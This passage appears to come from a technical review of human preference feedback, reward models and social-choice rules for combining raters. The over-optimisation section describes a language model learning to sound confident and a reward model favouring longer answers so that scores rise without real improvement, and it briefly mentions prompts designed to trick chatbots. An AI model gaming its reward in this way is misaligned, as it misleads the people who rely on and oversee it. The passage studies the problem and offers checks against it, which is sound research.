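In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Expert A first asked whether a response could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether it would encourage the person to seek help, and thought a safe but cold response could fail to do so. Expert C emphasised cultural context and gave high marks for boundaries only if the response explicitly said it came from an AI and not a professional, whereas A was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects coherent clinical philosophies, not measurement error.

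There are good reasons to believe part of this. C's explanation fits the ratings, although people can invent reasons for their choices, as Wu's swapped answers showed. C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for boundaries and was surprised that so few included the reminder. C's boundaries scores averaged 2.13, compared with 3.82 for A. The criteria also seem to have meant different things to different experts. Scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.90 for B but only 0.40 for A, so B may have treated them as nearly the same quality.

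Low intraclass correlations are weaker evidence, because they depend on how much the responses differ in quality. Suppose disagreement and error together contribute a variance of 0.5. If the responses range from terrible to excellent, with a variance of 1.5, the correlation is 0.75. If they are all fairly good, with a variance of 0.2, it is 0.29 with equally careful raters. All 360 responses came from four mainstream AI models, and A's scores averaged 4.19 out of 5, so a restricted range probably explains some of the low agreement, but it can't explain the large gap between A and C on boundaries.

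Some of the other statistics are also less striking than they look. Jafari and colleagues report that when A gave a 4 for boundaries, C gave a 2 in 96% of cases, but C gave a 2 in 92% of all cases. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was negative for boundaries (−0.203), which they interpret as one expert scoring high when the others scored low. A constant difference in strictness can also make alpha negative. If A gave every response a 4 and C gave every response a 2, alpha would be about −1, even though neither expert would have ranked any response above another.

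The rubric may have caused some of the disagreement. It requires a "clear role statement" for a 4 on boundaries, so C's demand for an explicit reminder was close to the written standard. It gives a 2 to responses that lack a disclaimer and overstep into diagnosis, so a response that lacks a disclaimer but doesn't overstep has no obvious score. The harm scales may also have caused confusion. The printed rubric defines 5 as no harm, but Jafari and colleagues interpret C's high scores (4.73 and 4.78) to mean that C saw the most harm. If the experts followed the printed rubric, C saw the least harm.

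Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would help, because one expert would have to abandon a clinical philosophy. But the developer could ask separately whether the response states that it comes from an AI and whether it should have. The experts would probably agree on the first question, and any disagreement on the second would be about values. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts judged narrower qualities of emotional support from AI. On a statistic where 1 means perfect agreement, they reached 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsement. These estimates are imprecise, but experts seem able to agree on mental health when the question is specific enough.

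A sample of three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, is too small and too narrow to show how much psychiatrists in general disagree. With three AI models as raters, Kishore's simulation estimated the variance in strictness at 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 4.1. Because each psychiatrist rated each response only once, Jafari and colleagues can't separate the psychiatrists' lasting differences on particular responses from carelessness. They acknowledge both limits and call their result an existence proof.

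### Diverging preferences

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied ordinary requests on a much larger scale, using two datasets with about 22,000 pairs of AI answers and several raters for each pair. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, raters disagreed about which answer was better, and at least one had more than a slight preference.

These figures alone don't show that raters want different things. Suppose four raters share a preference for answer A, and each picks it 80% of the time. All four will make the same choice only 41% of the time, so random error produces some disagreement on 59% of pairs. Even if each picks A 90% of the time, they disagree on 34% of pairs.

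Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for causes. Three of them read 50 disputed pairs from each dataset and noted what might have divided the raters, allowing more than one cause per pair:

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

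One user, for example, asked the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database. In one answer it described itself as a robust and scalable server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt. Raters who disagreed about these answers may have understood the request differently. If they disagreed about two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", a difference in taste seems the more likely cause.

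Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect raters' individual preferences rather than mistakes. This is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the answers instead of asking the raters. Most pairs of answers differ in length, so length is an easy explanation to find. The three researchers also agreed only moderately about the causes (0.59 and 0.58).

In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other. This is the best evidence that raters really differ, because a slip is less likely to produce a strong preference for the wrong answer than a weak one. But the retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed that strong preferences can be unstable too. Asking the same raters to judge these pairs again would show how many of the conflicts last.

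### What job ratings add

Employers faced disagreement between raters long before AI developers did. In *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000) analysed ratings from two datasets, of 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Seven people rated each manager, including two bosses, two peers and two subordinates. The analysis separated the effects of the manager's general performance, the manager's performance on particular dimensions, the rater's personal tendencies, the rater's position in the organisation and random error. Much of the variance came from individual raters. One person's scores for a manager tended to rise or fall together across dimensions, in a pattern that other raters didn't share.

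Researchers differ on how much of the disagreement between raters is bias. *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space* argues that differences between the ratings of bosses, peers and subordinates reflect alternative and perhaps equally valid views of the manager. A boss may see the results of a project, while a subordinate sees how the manager treats people. Mount and colleagues argued in 1998 that two peers agree no more with each other than a peer and a boss do, which would leave little room for views shared within each group. *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* disputes their claim.

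This defence of disagreement applies less well to human feedback, because raters usually read the same answer. They may still notice different things. For example, a doctor may spot a dangerous mistake that other raters miss. In that case the doctor is right about the mistake, and the other ratings are less valid as judgments of the answer's accuracy.

### Which view each pattern supports

| What happens | Likely source of the disagreement | View it supports |
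|---|---|---|
| It doesn't recur when the same raters judge again | Random error | Compatible with a shared prior preference |
| It recurs, even with different wording | Lasting tastes or lasting mistakes | Prior preferences, but perhaps no common scale |
| It changes with the wording, though the question means the same | Different considerations coming to mind | Preferences constructed while answering |
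| It disappears when the question is more specific | Different constructs under one label | None in particular, since the question was faulty |
| Raters agree on every criterion but not on the overall score | Different weights | Compatible with prior preferences, but someone must choose the weights, as the formative view holds |

Disagreement between raters is therefore poor evidence that they lacked prior preferences. C's ratings may have reflected C's own standard very accurately, but they count against the assumption that all three psychiatrists were measuring one shared quality. More ratings from all three wouldn't settle whether an AI ought to remind users that it isn't a professional. The system's builders have to decide that or let others decide. A later section covers ways to combine the ratings of people who disagree.

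The reflective model fits well when raters agree with each other nearly as much as they agree with themselves. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people judged unfamiliar faces twice. For gender, a person's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.87, and different people's ratings correlated at 0.79. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that about 91% of the stable variance was shared. For dominance, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37, which suggests that only about 60% was shared.

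Raters of AI answers sometimes disagree very little. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 AI responses, and the average correlation between two people's scores was 0.967. This leaves little room for differences in taste or in how they read the question, although a bias that all nine shared could still have affected the scores.

A single agreement figure for a whole dataset can hide large differences between items. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) sorted the items in three benchmarks by how much human raters agreed. Depending on the benchmark and criterion, raters reached only partial consensus on 29% to 60% of items and low consensus on another 3% to 50%. A developer may therefore be justified in treating disagreement as noise for some prompts in a dataset but not for others.

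## What the choice of model changes in reward modelling

A developer can train the same reward model on the same data whichever of the three views is right. The views differ on what the resulting score estimates, and therefore on how to check it and what to do when raters disagree.

### What the score estimates

If ratings are noisy effects of prior preferences, a reward model's score estimates a hidden utility. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) proves that this can work even though each answer usually appears in only one comparison, because the model learns from features that answers share. With enough data, and under certain conditions, the differences between its scores approach the true differences in utility. But the proof assumes that true utilities exist. Developers usually check a reward model's accuracy on comparisons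 held out of training. If the target is a hidden utility, this check isn't enough, because a model that shares the raters' biases will do better on it than one that doesn't. Developers also need outside evidence, such as answers with known mistakes.

If raters construct their preferences, the reward model's score predicts what they would choose under one way of asking. The earlier rater, for example, picked the funnier goldfish poem 67% of the time, but only 33% of the time after a question about rhythm. A reward model trained on an equal mix of the two situations gives the poems equal scores, which is wrong in both. A developer who records the situation can supply it to the model as an extra input. Held-out accuracy is then a good check for the ways of asking in the training data, but the developer has to test separately whether the scores carry over to others.

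If the ratings define the standard, a reward model's score predicts the verdict of the rating procedure. In the earlier vote on a chatbot's tone, a reward model that favours the formal tone predicts the verdict correctly but matches only 55% of the individual votes. On this view, held-out accuracy is enough to validate a reward model, provided that the held-out items are verdicts from the full procedure. Datasets like InstructGPT's contain few such verdicts, because most comparisons have only one contractor's judgment.

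Accuracy on one test may also be a poor guide to accuracy on another. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 open reward models on RewardBench, a popular set of comparisons, and on newer benchmarks. As accuracy on RewardBench rose from about 80% to over 90%, results on the newer benchmarks didn't consistently improve. One of the paper's own models scored 93.7% on RewardBench and 70.6% on a benchmark of real human preferences. The lower figure may partly reflect disagreement between people, which a model that gives each answer a single score can't predict.

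### When some raters care more than others

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A by 2 units of utility and 40% prefer answer B by 4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first group picks A 88% of the time and the second group picks it 2% of the time. A therefore wins 54% of comparisons (0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.02), so a reward model trained on everyone's choices scores A 0.14 above B. But B's average utility is 0.4 higher than A's (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4).

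The two disagree because once a preference is strong, making it stronger barely changes how often someone chooses the preferred option. Someone who prefers B by 4 units already picks it 98% of the time. Even if the minority preferred B by 400 units, A would still win 53% of comparisons.

Collecting more data wouldn't help if each anonymous rater still made only one choice, because the data couldn't distinguish this population from one in which every rater preferred A by 0.14. A would also win 54% of the time in that second population, but there the average utility would favour A. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved a general version of this result: no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, however many there are.

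They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the criterion the rater applied. In their invented example, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on its customers' preferences. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most customers but seriously harms the students who need it.

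Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that if the developer compares every pair equally often, the pooled Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their average win rate, a rule known in voting theory as the Borda count. This can give the wrong order even when the majority prefers the answer with the higher average utility in every pair. Suppose raters agree that B is worth 2 and C is worth 0, but half of them value A at 6.5 and half at −1.5. If each rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, A has the highest average utility and narrowly beats B, but the fit ranks B first because B beats C much more often than A does.

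| Answer | Average utility | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | – | 51% | 59% | 55% |
| B | 2.0 | 49% | – | 88% | 69% |
| C | 0 | 41% | 12% | – | 26% |

The pooled fit puts B about 0.4 above A, although A has the highest average utility and beats both B and C. If the developer had left C out, the same method would have put A first. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reports the same weakness in direct preference optimisation, where the best solution depends on how the developer samples the answers, even with infinite data.

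But average utility isn't necessarily the right goal. It requires comparing how strong different people's preferences are, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If the raters are voters, A's 54% may just be the result of the vote.

### Reward models that output a distribution

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible utilities. In one version, it outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each answer, and the probability that a rater picks A is

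P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the area under a standard normal curve. This is Thurstone's law with uncorrelated impressions. A large variance suggests that something outside the answer affects how raters judge it.

The method was tested on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The reward models had no information about which criterion applied. Differences between answers accounted for 0.89 of the variance in utility for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. This drop showed that the method had detected the mixture of criteria.

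The researchers then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour, and counted how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. A standard model did so 52.4% of the time when trained on helpfulness alone, 3.7% when trained on harmlessness alone and 25.1% when trained on both. A distributional model, which assigned probabilities to a set of possible utilities, did worse than the standard model trained on both when they used its average (32.1%), but the rate fell to 13.4% when they scored each answer near the bottom of its range. The distributional model's accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the standard model.

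We can't tell from a wide reward distribution alone which kind of disagreement produced it. The distribution also depends on assumptions about its shape that we can't fully test using only people's choices. Someone who uses a distributional model can still hold that feedback reflects prior preferences, since *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model as a special case of a distributional one.

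### The Sign Estimator

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, keep one score per answer but change the penalty used in training. The standard penalty fits the scores to percentages such as 51%, 59% and 88%, which no single set of scores can match. The Sign Estimator instead minimises the number of choices that contradict the model's order. In the example with three answers, the order A-B-C agrees with the majority on every pair and so contradicts the fewest choices. It also matches the order of average utilities.

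The Sign Estimator is guaranteed to recover this order only if raters' differences are symmetric around the average, as they are for A in that example. The example with 60% and 40% breaks this assumption, because 60% of raters are 2.4 units above the average and 40% are 3.6 units below it. The Sign Estimator would follow the majority and choose A, the same mistake the standard method makes. The assumption holds for common economic models with normally distributed tastes, but not when a small group has much more at stake, such as the students who need Pell Grants.

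Aouad and colleagues tested the Sign Estimator on 200 simulated people. They gave a language model summaries of real people's survey answers and asked how likely each person would be to prefer one answer over another, for 43,834 pairs. They calculated the average utility from these probabilities and compared it with each method's estimate. The Sign Estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true directions of preference from 63° with the standard method to 41°, and the share of pairs ordered wrongly from about 13% to under 8%.

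This result is encouraging, especially as the simulated people didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption. But one language model supplied all the preferences, and real people may differ in other ways. According to a summary of the ICML 2026 version of *The Sign Estimator*, the method also predicted preferences more accurately than the standard method on real human feedback. That is useful evidence about choices, although nobody can observe average utility in real data. The method also needs a lot of data, because its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as many.

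### Using response times to measure strength

A developer who wants to know how strongly raters feel could record how long they take to choose. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which noisy evidence accumulates in the rater's mind until it reaches a threshold for one answer. A stronger preference makes the evidence accumulate faster, so the rater decides sooner. Without the response times, the model gives the same choice probabilities as Bradley-Terry.

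In the example with 60% and 40%, the raters who prefer B by 4 would take 37% less time on average than those who prefer A by 2. Echenique and colleagues proved that such differences in response time are enough to recover the average utility, even from one choice per anonymous rater, if all raters have the same threshold. Response times can also replace some assumptions about random error, as *Time will tell* (2018) showed for choices in general.

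The evidence for using response times comes so far from simulations and a study in which 98 people chose between a smaller payment today and $10 later. On a scale where 1 means that the estimated and target preferences point in the same direction, combining response times with choices reached about 0.998, compared with about 0.994 for choices alone. Response times may be harder to interpret when people rate AI answers, because raters spend much of their time reading and a quick choice may reflect carelessness rather than a strong preference. Standard preference datasets don't yet include response times, so it is unclear how well the method would work on them.

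### Random swaps and structured errors

Even if all raters agreed, some labels would be wrong. Wu tested how wrong labels affect reward models. He trained two models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on HH-RLHF's 160,800 training comparisons after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of them. He then measured the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers in an unaltered test set. The margin halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. With 10% of the labels swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points.

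Wu sees this as a warning that accuracy hides damage, but the Bradley-Terry model also predicts it. Suppose raters pick A over B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 1. Randomly swapping 20% of the labels lowers A's win rate to 64% and the difference to 0.57, so A stays ahead by a little over half the original margin. With enough data, random swaps can't reverse the order unless they affect more than half of the labels. With limited data they can. After 10% of the labels were swapped, the model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from one trained on the original labels.

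Structured errors push choices in a consistent direction, so they can reverse the ranking of two responses however much data there is. If response A is better than response B by 0.5, but B's confident tone adds 1 to its apparent quality, A wins only 38% of comparisons.

Wu also swapped all the labels in the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins. This nearly destroyed the signal in both models, whereas swapping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. He points out that close pairs are also the ones where outside influences are most likely to sway a judgment. But raters who can't decide would get only about half of the close pairs wrong, so the experiment is a better guide to what would happen if the wording or layout consistently pushed raters the wrong way on them.

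### Does a reward model need the Bradley-Terry formula?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model often only needs to put answers in the right order. If a developer generates several answers and uses the one with the highest score, scores of 1, 2 and 3 lead to the same choice as scores of 1, 10 and 50. They propose training an ordinary classifier to predict from a single answer whether it won its comparison, and using the classifier's log-odds as the score.

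This avoids assuming a particular distribution of errors but still assumes that the answers have one true order. In the example with three answers, the classifier would learn the average win rates of 55% for A and 69% for B, and so make the same mistake as the pooled fit.

The size of the gaps between scores also matters when the developer trains a language model with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. If the penalty has a weight of 1, training ideally multiplies the odds of one answer over another by 2.7 when the first scores 1 point higher, and by 20 when it scores 3 points higher. Two reward models that rank answers in the same order can therefore produce different language models.

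In practice, better data may matter more than a better formula. Liu and colleagues on the Skywork team used only the Bradley-Terry formula, with 26 million carefully selected comparisons, and their best model outperformed all other open reward models on seven benchmarks. Several developers had changed the training penalty of one of the team's earlier models, but none of these variants did better on average than the original. Success on benchmarks, like a good fit to the data, isn't evidence of hidden utilities.

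Sun and colleagues also recommend asking raters to compare answers to different prompts. Such answers tend to differ more in quality, so raters should make fewer mistakes. In one of their calculations, doubling the variance in quality raises the share of correctly ordered pairs from 67% to 73%. The argument works if every answer already has a utility on a common scale. If raters construct preferences, comparing a goldfish poem with an answer about South Africa's president may raise considerations that wouldn't arise when comparing two answers to the same prompt.

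### Causal reward models

A reward model can predict choices well without having learned what caused them. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) analyse the prompt and answers as a treatment, like a drug in a medical study, and the rater's choice as the outcome. They want to know what a rater would have chosen if, for example, an answer had been more concise but otherwise the same.

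Ordinary preference data can show how much raters value each feature of a text only under certain conditions. The texts raters see must be unrelated to their preferences. This condition often fails when raters write their own prompts, as they did for PRISM. Medical experts may ask about obscure topics, receive answers full of jargon and prefer those answers. A reward model trained on their choices may then favour jargon for everyone who asks about those topics. The data must also contain every relevant combination of features. Complete answers are rarely short, so it is hard to tell how much raters value completeness and brevity separately.

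A developer can reduce these problems by assigning prompts at random, recording relevant facts about raters, and rewriting answers to separate features that usually occur together. These steps would help on all three views, because even a developer who treats ratings as verdicts needs to predict verdicts on new answers.

The causal approach assumes that each rater has one potential choice for any given prompt and pair of answers. If raters instead construct their preferences when asked, there may be no such choice until the developer specifies the wording and format of the task and the questions that came before it. The "treatment" would then have to include these details as well as the prompt and answers.

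### Over-optimisation

When a developer trains a language model to score highly, the score may keep rising after the answers stop improving. This is called *over-optimisation*, and where the failure lies depends on which view one takes.

If there is a hidden utility, choosing the answer with the highest score also selects for error in the score. Suppose the score is the true utility plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. The highest-scoring of 64 answers will on average score 3.3 standard deviations (of true utility) above the mean, but half of that lead is error. Wu's experiment shows an extreme case. He generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used reward models to pick the best. For a model trained with half of its labels swapped, the top score rose as it chose from more answers, but the model trained on the original labels rated its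 picks no better than random ones. The corrupted model's scores still tended to rise with answer length (a rank correlation of 0.39), so selecting by score would tend to favour longer answers.

If raters construct their preferences when asked, training can exploit how they are asked. Raters who compare two answers for a minute may favour the more confident one, and a language model can learn to sound confident. The reward model might correctly predict that raters would choose these answers, so more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem. But people who later act on the answers might judge them very differently.

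If the ratings and rules define the standard, training can exploit gaps in the definition. In the painkiller example, a rubric without a safety criterion would give full marks to an answer that leaves out the warning about alcohol. The reward model would be applying the rubric correctly, so the remedy is to change the rubric.

The developer can look for all three failures by examining the optimised answers again:

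| Check | Sign of trouble | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ask new raters the same question | They like the answers less than the reward model predicted | The reward model mispredicts raters' judgments |
| Ask people after they have used the answers | The answers win under the original question but not this one | Training exploited the way of asking |
| Ask those who wrote the rules to read high-scoring answers | They want to change the rules | The definition has a gap |

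A defender of prior preferences could accept the second diagnosis but describe the original question as a biased instrument.

### Data that would help a developer choose

A developer could better tell whether raters have different preferences or all share a weak one by asking the same raters some questions twice and recording who gave each answer. In the example with 60% and 40%, A would win 54% of comparisons, and a rater's two choices would match 86% of the time if the errors were independent. If everyone instead preferred A by 0.14, A would still win 54% of comparisons, but a rater's two choices would match only 50% of the time. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that even one more choice from the same rater, on another pair, allows a partial correction for differences between raters. With full feedback from each type of rater, a developer can learn the policy with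 the highest average utility.

Knowing which rater made each choice is less useful when each rater makes only a few. Aouad and colleagues also tried sorting raters into types in their simulation, with five choices from each rater. Two types improved on the standard method, but three or five gave worse results than two.

A developer could test whether one score per answer is enough by collecting feedback in several question formats. They could train one reward model that gives each answer a single score and another that gives it a separate score for each format, then test both on new raters. If the second predicts their feedback clearly better, the question format matters. Using different formats can also reveal differences between raters. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that developers need three-way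 comparisons when they can't observe how raters differ.

Finally, developers should record the instructions for each judgment. Siththaranjan and colleagues could check whether their method had detected two criteria, but only because HH-RLHF keeps the helpfulness and harmlessness data apart. The Skywork team attached a written guideline to each comparison. A language model drafted the guidelines, and people checked and edited the ones for the human-verified comparisons. With records like these, a developer could change the guideline for a random half of the raters, for example by telling them to ignore tone. If those raters' choices change as the new guideline requires, the reward model is learning a standard that depends on the instructions. If they barely change, the raters are probably applying their own standard.

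## What the choice of model changes in combining raters

A developer who has several people's judgments of the same answers needs a rule for combining them. If the raters are trying to find something out, a good rule usually gives the correct result, but if they want different things, accuracy can't settle which rule to use.

### When there is a right answer

Suppose five raters judge whether a dose of medication is safe. Each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has a probability of

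10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

A majority of 25 such raters is right 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. These figures follow from the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem also works in reverse, so if each rater is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right only 2% of the time.

The independence assumption matters most in large groups. Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time on four-fifths of the questions, but only 20% of the time on the rest, where a common misconception misleads people. Each rater is right 60% of the time overall, and a majority of five is right 68% of the time, about the same as if their errors were independent. But the accuracy of larger groups levels off at 80%, because they almost always get the misleading questions wrong.

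If some raters know more than others, equal votes waste information. Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that the best weight for an independent rater who is right with probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). A doctor who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and a rater who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4. The doctor should therefore outvote five such raters.

Condorcet's approach extends to rankings. In an example from *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, 23 people rank three options, which could be three answers from a chatbot:

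| Number of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Three well-known voting rules pick three different winners:

- **Borda count** gives two points for a first place and one for a second. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20.
- **Instant runoff** eliminates C, which has the fewest first places. A then beats B by 12 to 11.
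- **Ranked pairs** compares the answers two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10) and C to A (15 to 8), which is a cycle. The rule drops the narrowest result, A over B, and B wins.

In *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (1988), the economist Peyton Young treated voting rules as ways of estimating a true ranking. Suppose such a ranking exists and each person has the same chance, above 50%, of ordering any two answers correctly. The ranking most likely to be true is then the one that contradicts the fewest pairwise judgments. In this example it is B-C-A, which contradicts 30 of the 69 judgments.

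Which answer is most likely to be best also depends on how accurate people are. If all six rankings are equally likely beforehand and people order pairs correctly 60% of the time, B has a 55% chance of being the best answer and C has 39%. If they are right only 52% of the time, C leads with 38% to B's 36%. Young showed more generally that the Borda count is the best guide to the top answer when voters are barely better than chance. A developer could therefore choose a rule by testing raters on questions with known answers. But Young's argument and the jury theorem apply to two goldfish poems only if one of them really is better.

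### When there is no right answer

Suppose three raters score answer A at 5, 5 and 1, and answer B at 3, 3 and 4. A has the higher mean (3.7 against 3.3) and median (5 against 3). B wins under a rule that protects the worst-off rater, because its lowest score is 3 and A's is 1.

If the scores estimate a quality that all three raters perceive, the third rater's 1 may be a mistake, and more ratings would help the developer find out. But if the third rater wants something different, more ratings can't show how much that person's dissatisfaction should count.

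On the formative view, the rule for combining scores and the choice of raters are both part of the definition of a good answer. If the developer recruits two more people who agree with the third, B wins by the mean (3.6 against 2.6) and by the median (4 against 1). The rule and the choice of raters therefore each need a justification. Protecting the worst-off makes sense if a low score means that an answer could hurt someone, but less sense for tone, where it would let one fussy rater overrule everyone else.

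Raters who know that their scores count as votes may also exaggerate. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* describes a rater who thinks an answer deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. By giving it a 0 instead, this rater lowers the mean from 5 to 4, closer to the desired 3. If the scores were combined by taking the median, the result would be 6 either way, and the rater would gain nothing by exaggerating.

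The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet two modest requirements for every possible set of rankings, unless one person's preferences always prevail. The first requirement is that if everyone prefers A to B, the group's ranking puts A above B. The second is that the group's order of A and B depends only on how people order those two. Most practical rules give up the second requirement, so adding or removing another answer can change which of two answers ranks higher.

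### Voting problems inside a reward model

Pooled reward models have this weakness because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues showed, they can rank answers by Borda count. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank colours. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Borda count gives red 7 points and blue 6, so red wins although most people put blue first.

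Red is a defensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. The larger problem is that if we remove green, blue beats red by 3 to 2. Everyone ranks green directly below red, so green is like a worse version of red. Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, and the number of versions in the dataset could decide which answer wins. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but the developer still has to define which answers count as similar.

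Developers can also change the voting rule without meaning to. Many replace several raters' judgments of a pair with the majority's verdict before training, which leads to the *Copeland rule*, where answers are ranked by how many others they beat by majority vote. In the previous section's three-answer example, the pooled fit put B first, but majority labels would put A first because it narrowly beats both of the others.

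Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that standard Bradley-Terry training can violate two requirements from voting theory if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. This can happen even when the developer has every rater's complete ranking. *Unanimity* requires that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires the reward model to follow the majority on every pair, provided that the majority's choices form a ranking it can represent.

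A small example, adapted from theirs, shows how unanimity can fail. Each poem has a score for length and a score for humour, both measured relative to poem C. Two-thirds of raters prefer longer and funnier poems, and give humour twice as much weight as length. The other third care only about length and prefer shorter poems. Every rater compares every pair of poems and always picks the one they value more.

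| Poem | Length | Humour | Value to the majority | Value to the minority | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 0.87 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.54 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C, revised | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

All the raters prefer the revised version of C, which is slightly shorter and slightly funnier. But the fit gives length a weight of 0.33 and humour a weight of 0.21, so the revision lowers the reward. These weights come mostly from comparisons with A and B, where the differences are large. The comparison between the two versions of C is the only one on which all the raters agree, but it has little influence on the weights because the difference is so small.

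A reward model that violates unanimity is faulty on any of the three views, because it contradicts every rater. Violating majority consistency is clearly a fault only if the raters are voters, because on a question of fact a doctor may be right when the majority is wrong.

Unanimity can also fail with more flexible reward models. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) proved this for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width. They restored unanimity for weighted-sum rewards by changing the data instead, using an idealised dataset in which the same distance separates the two answers in every pair and the comparisons cover every direction of difference evenly. Even with this dataset, majority consistency can fail. They consider unanimity most relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles,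 such as helpfulness and honesty, because large groups of raters seldom all agree.

Other researchers have qualified these results. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does follow majorities if a single rater labels each comparison, as in most of InstructGPT's data. But with only one label per pair, the developer can't see whether most people would have agreed with it. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy point out an incorrect value in Ge and colleagues' proof but say it can be corrected. They also designed a training method that penalises violations of the two requirements, which produced 16% fewer violations than Bradley-Terry training on a dataset of real people's preferences.

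Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. The proofs show that these failures can happen but not how often they do. Developers also often train a reward model's features along with its weights.

### How much average utility a method can lose

Suppose that 20% of raters value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while 80% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. Each rater follows a Bradley-Terry model that multiplies differences in value by 5, so raters in the first group pick A more than 99% of the time and raters in the second pick it about 38% of the time. A wins half of its comparisons (0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378 = 0.50), and so does every other answer. But A's average value is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the others. If each anonymous rater makes only one choice, no method can pick out A, however many raters take part.

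Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, used a population like this to prove a limit on all methods. They define a method's *distortion* as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the multiplier is β, no method that gets one comparison per rater can guarantee a distortion below

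(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible answers. For a β of 5, this is about 2.5. The worst case for standard RLHF is higher, at roughly β or more when β is large. It can grow exponentially with β once the developer limits how far the language model may drift from its starting point.

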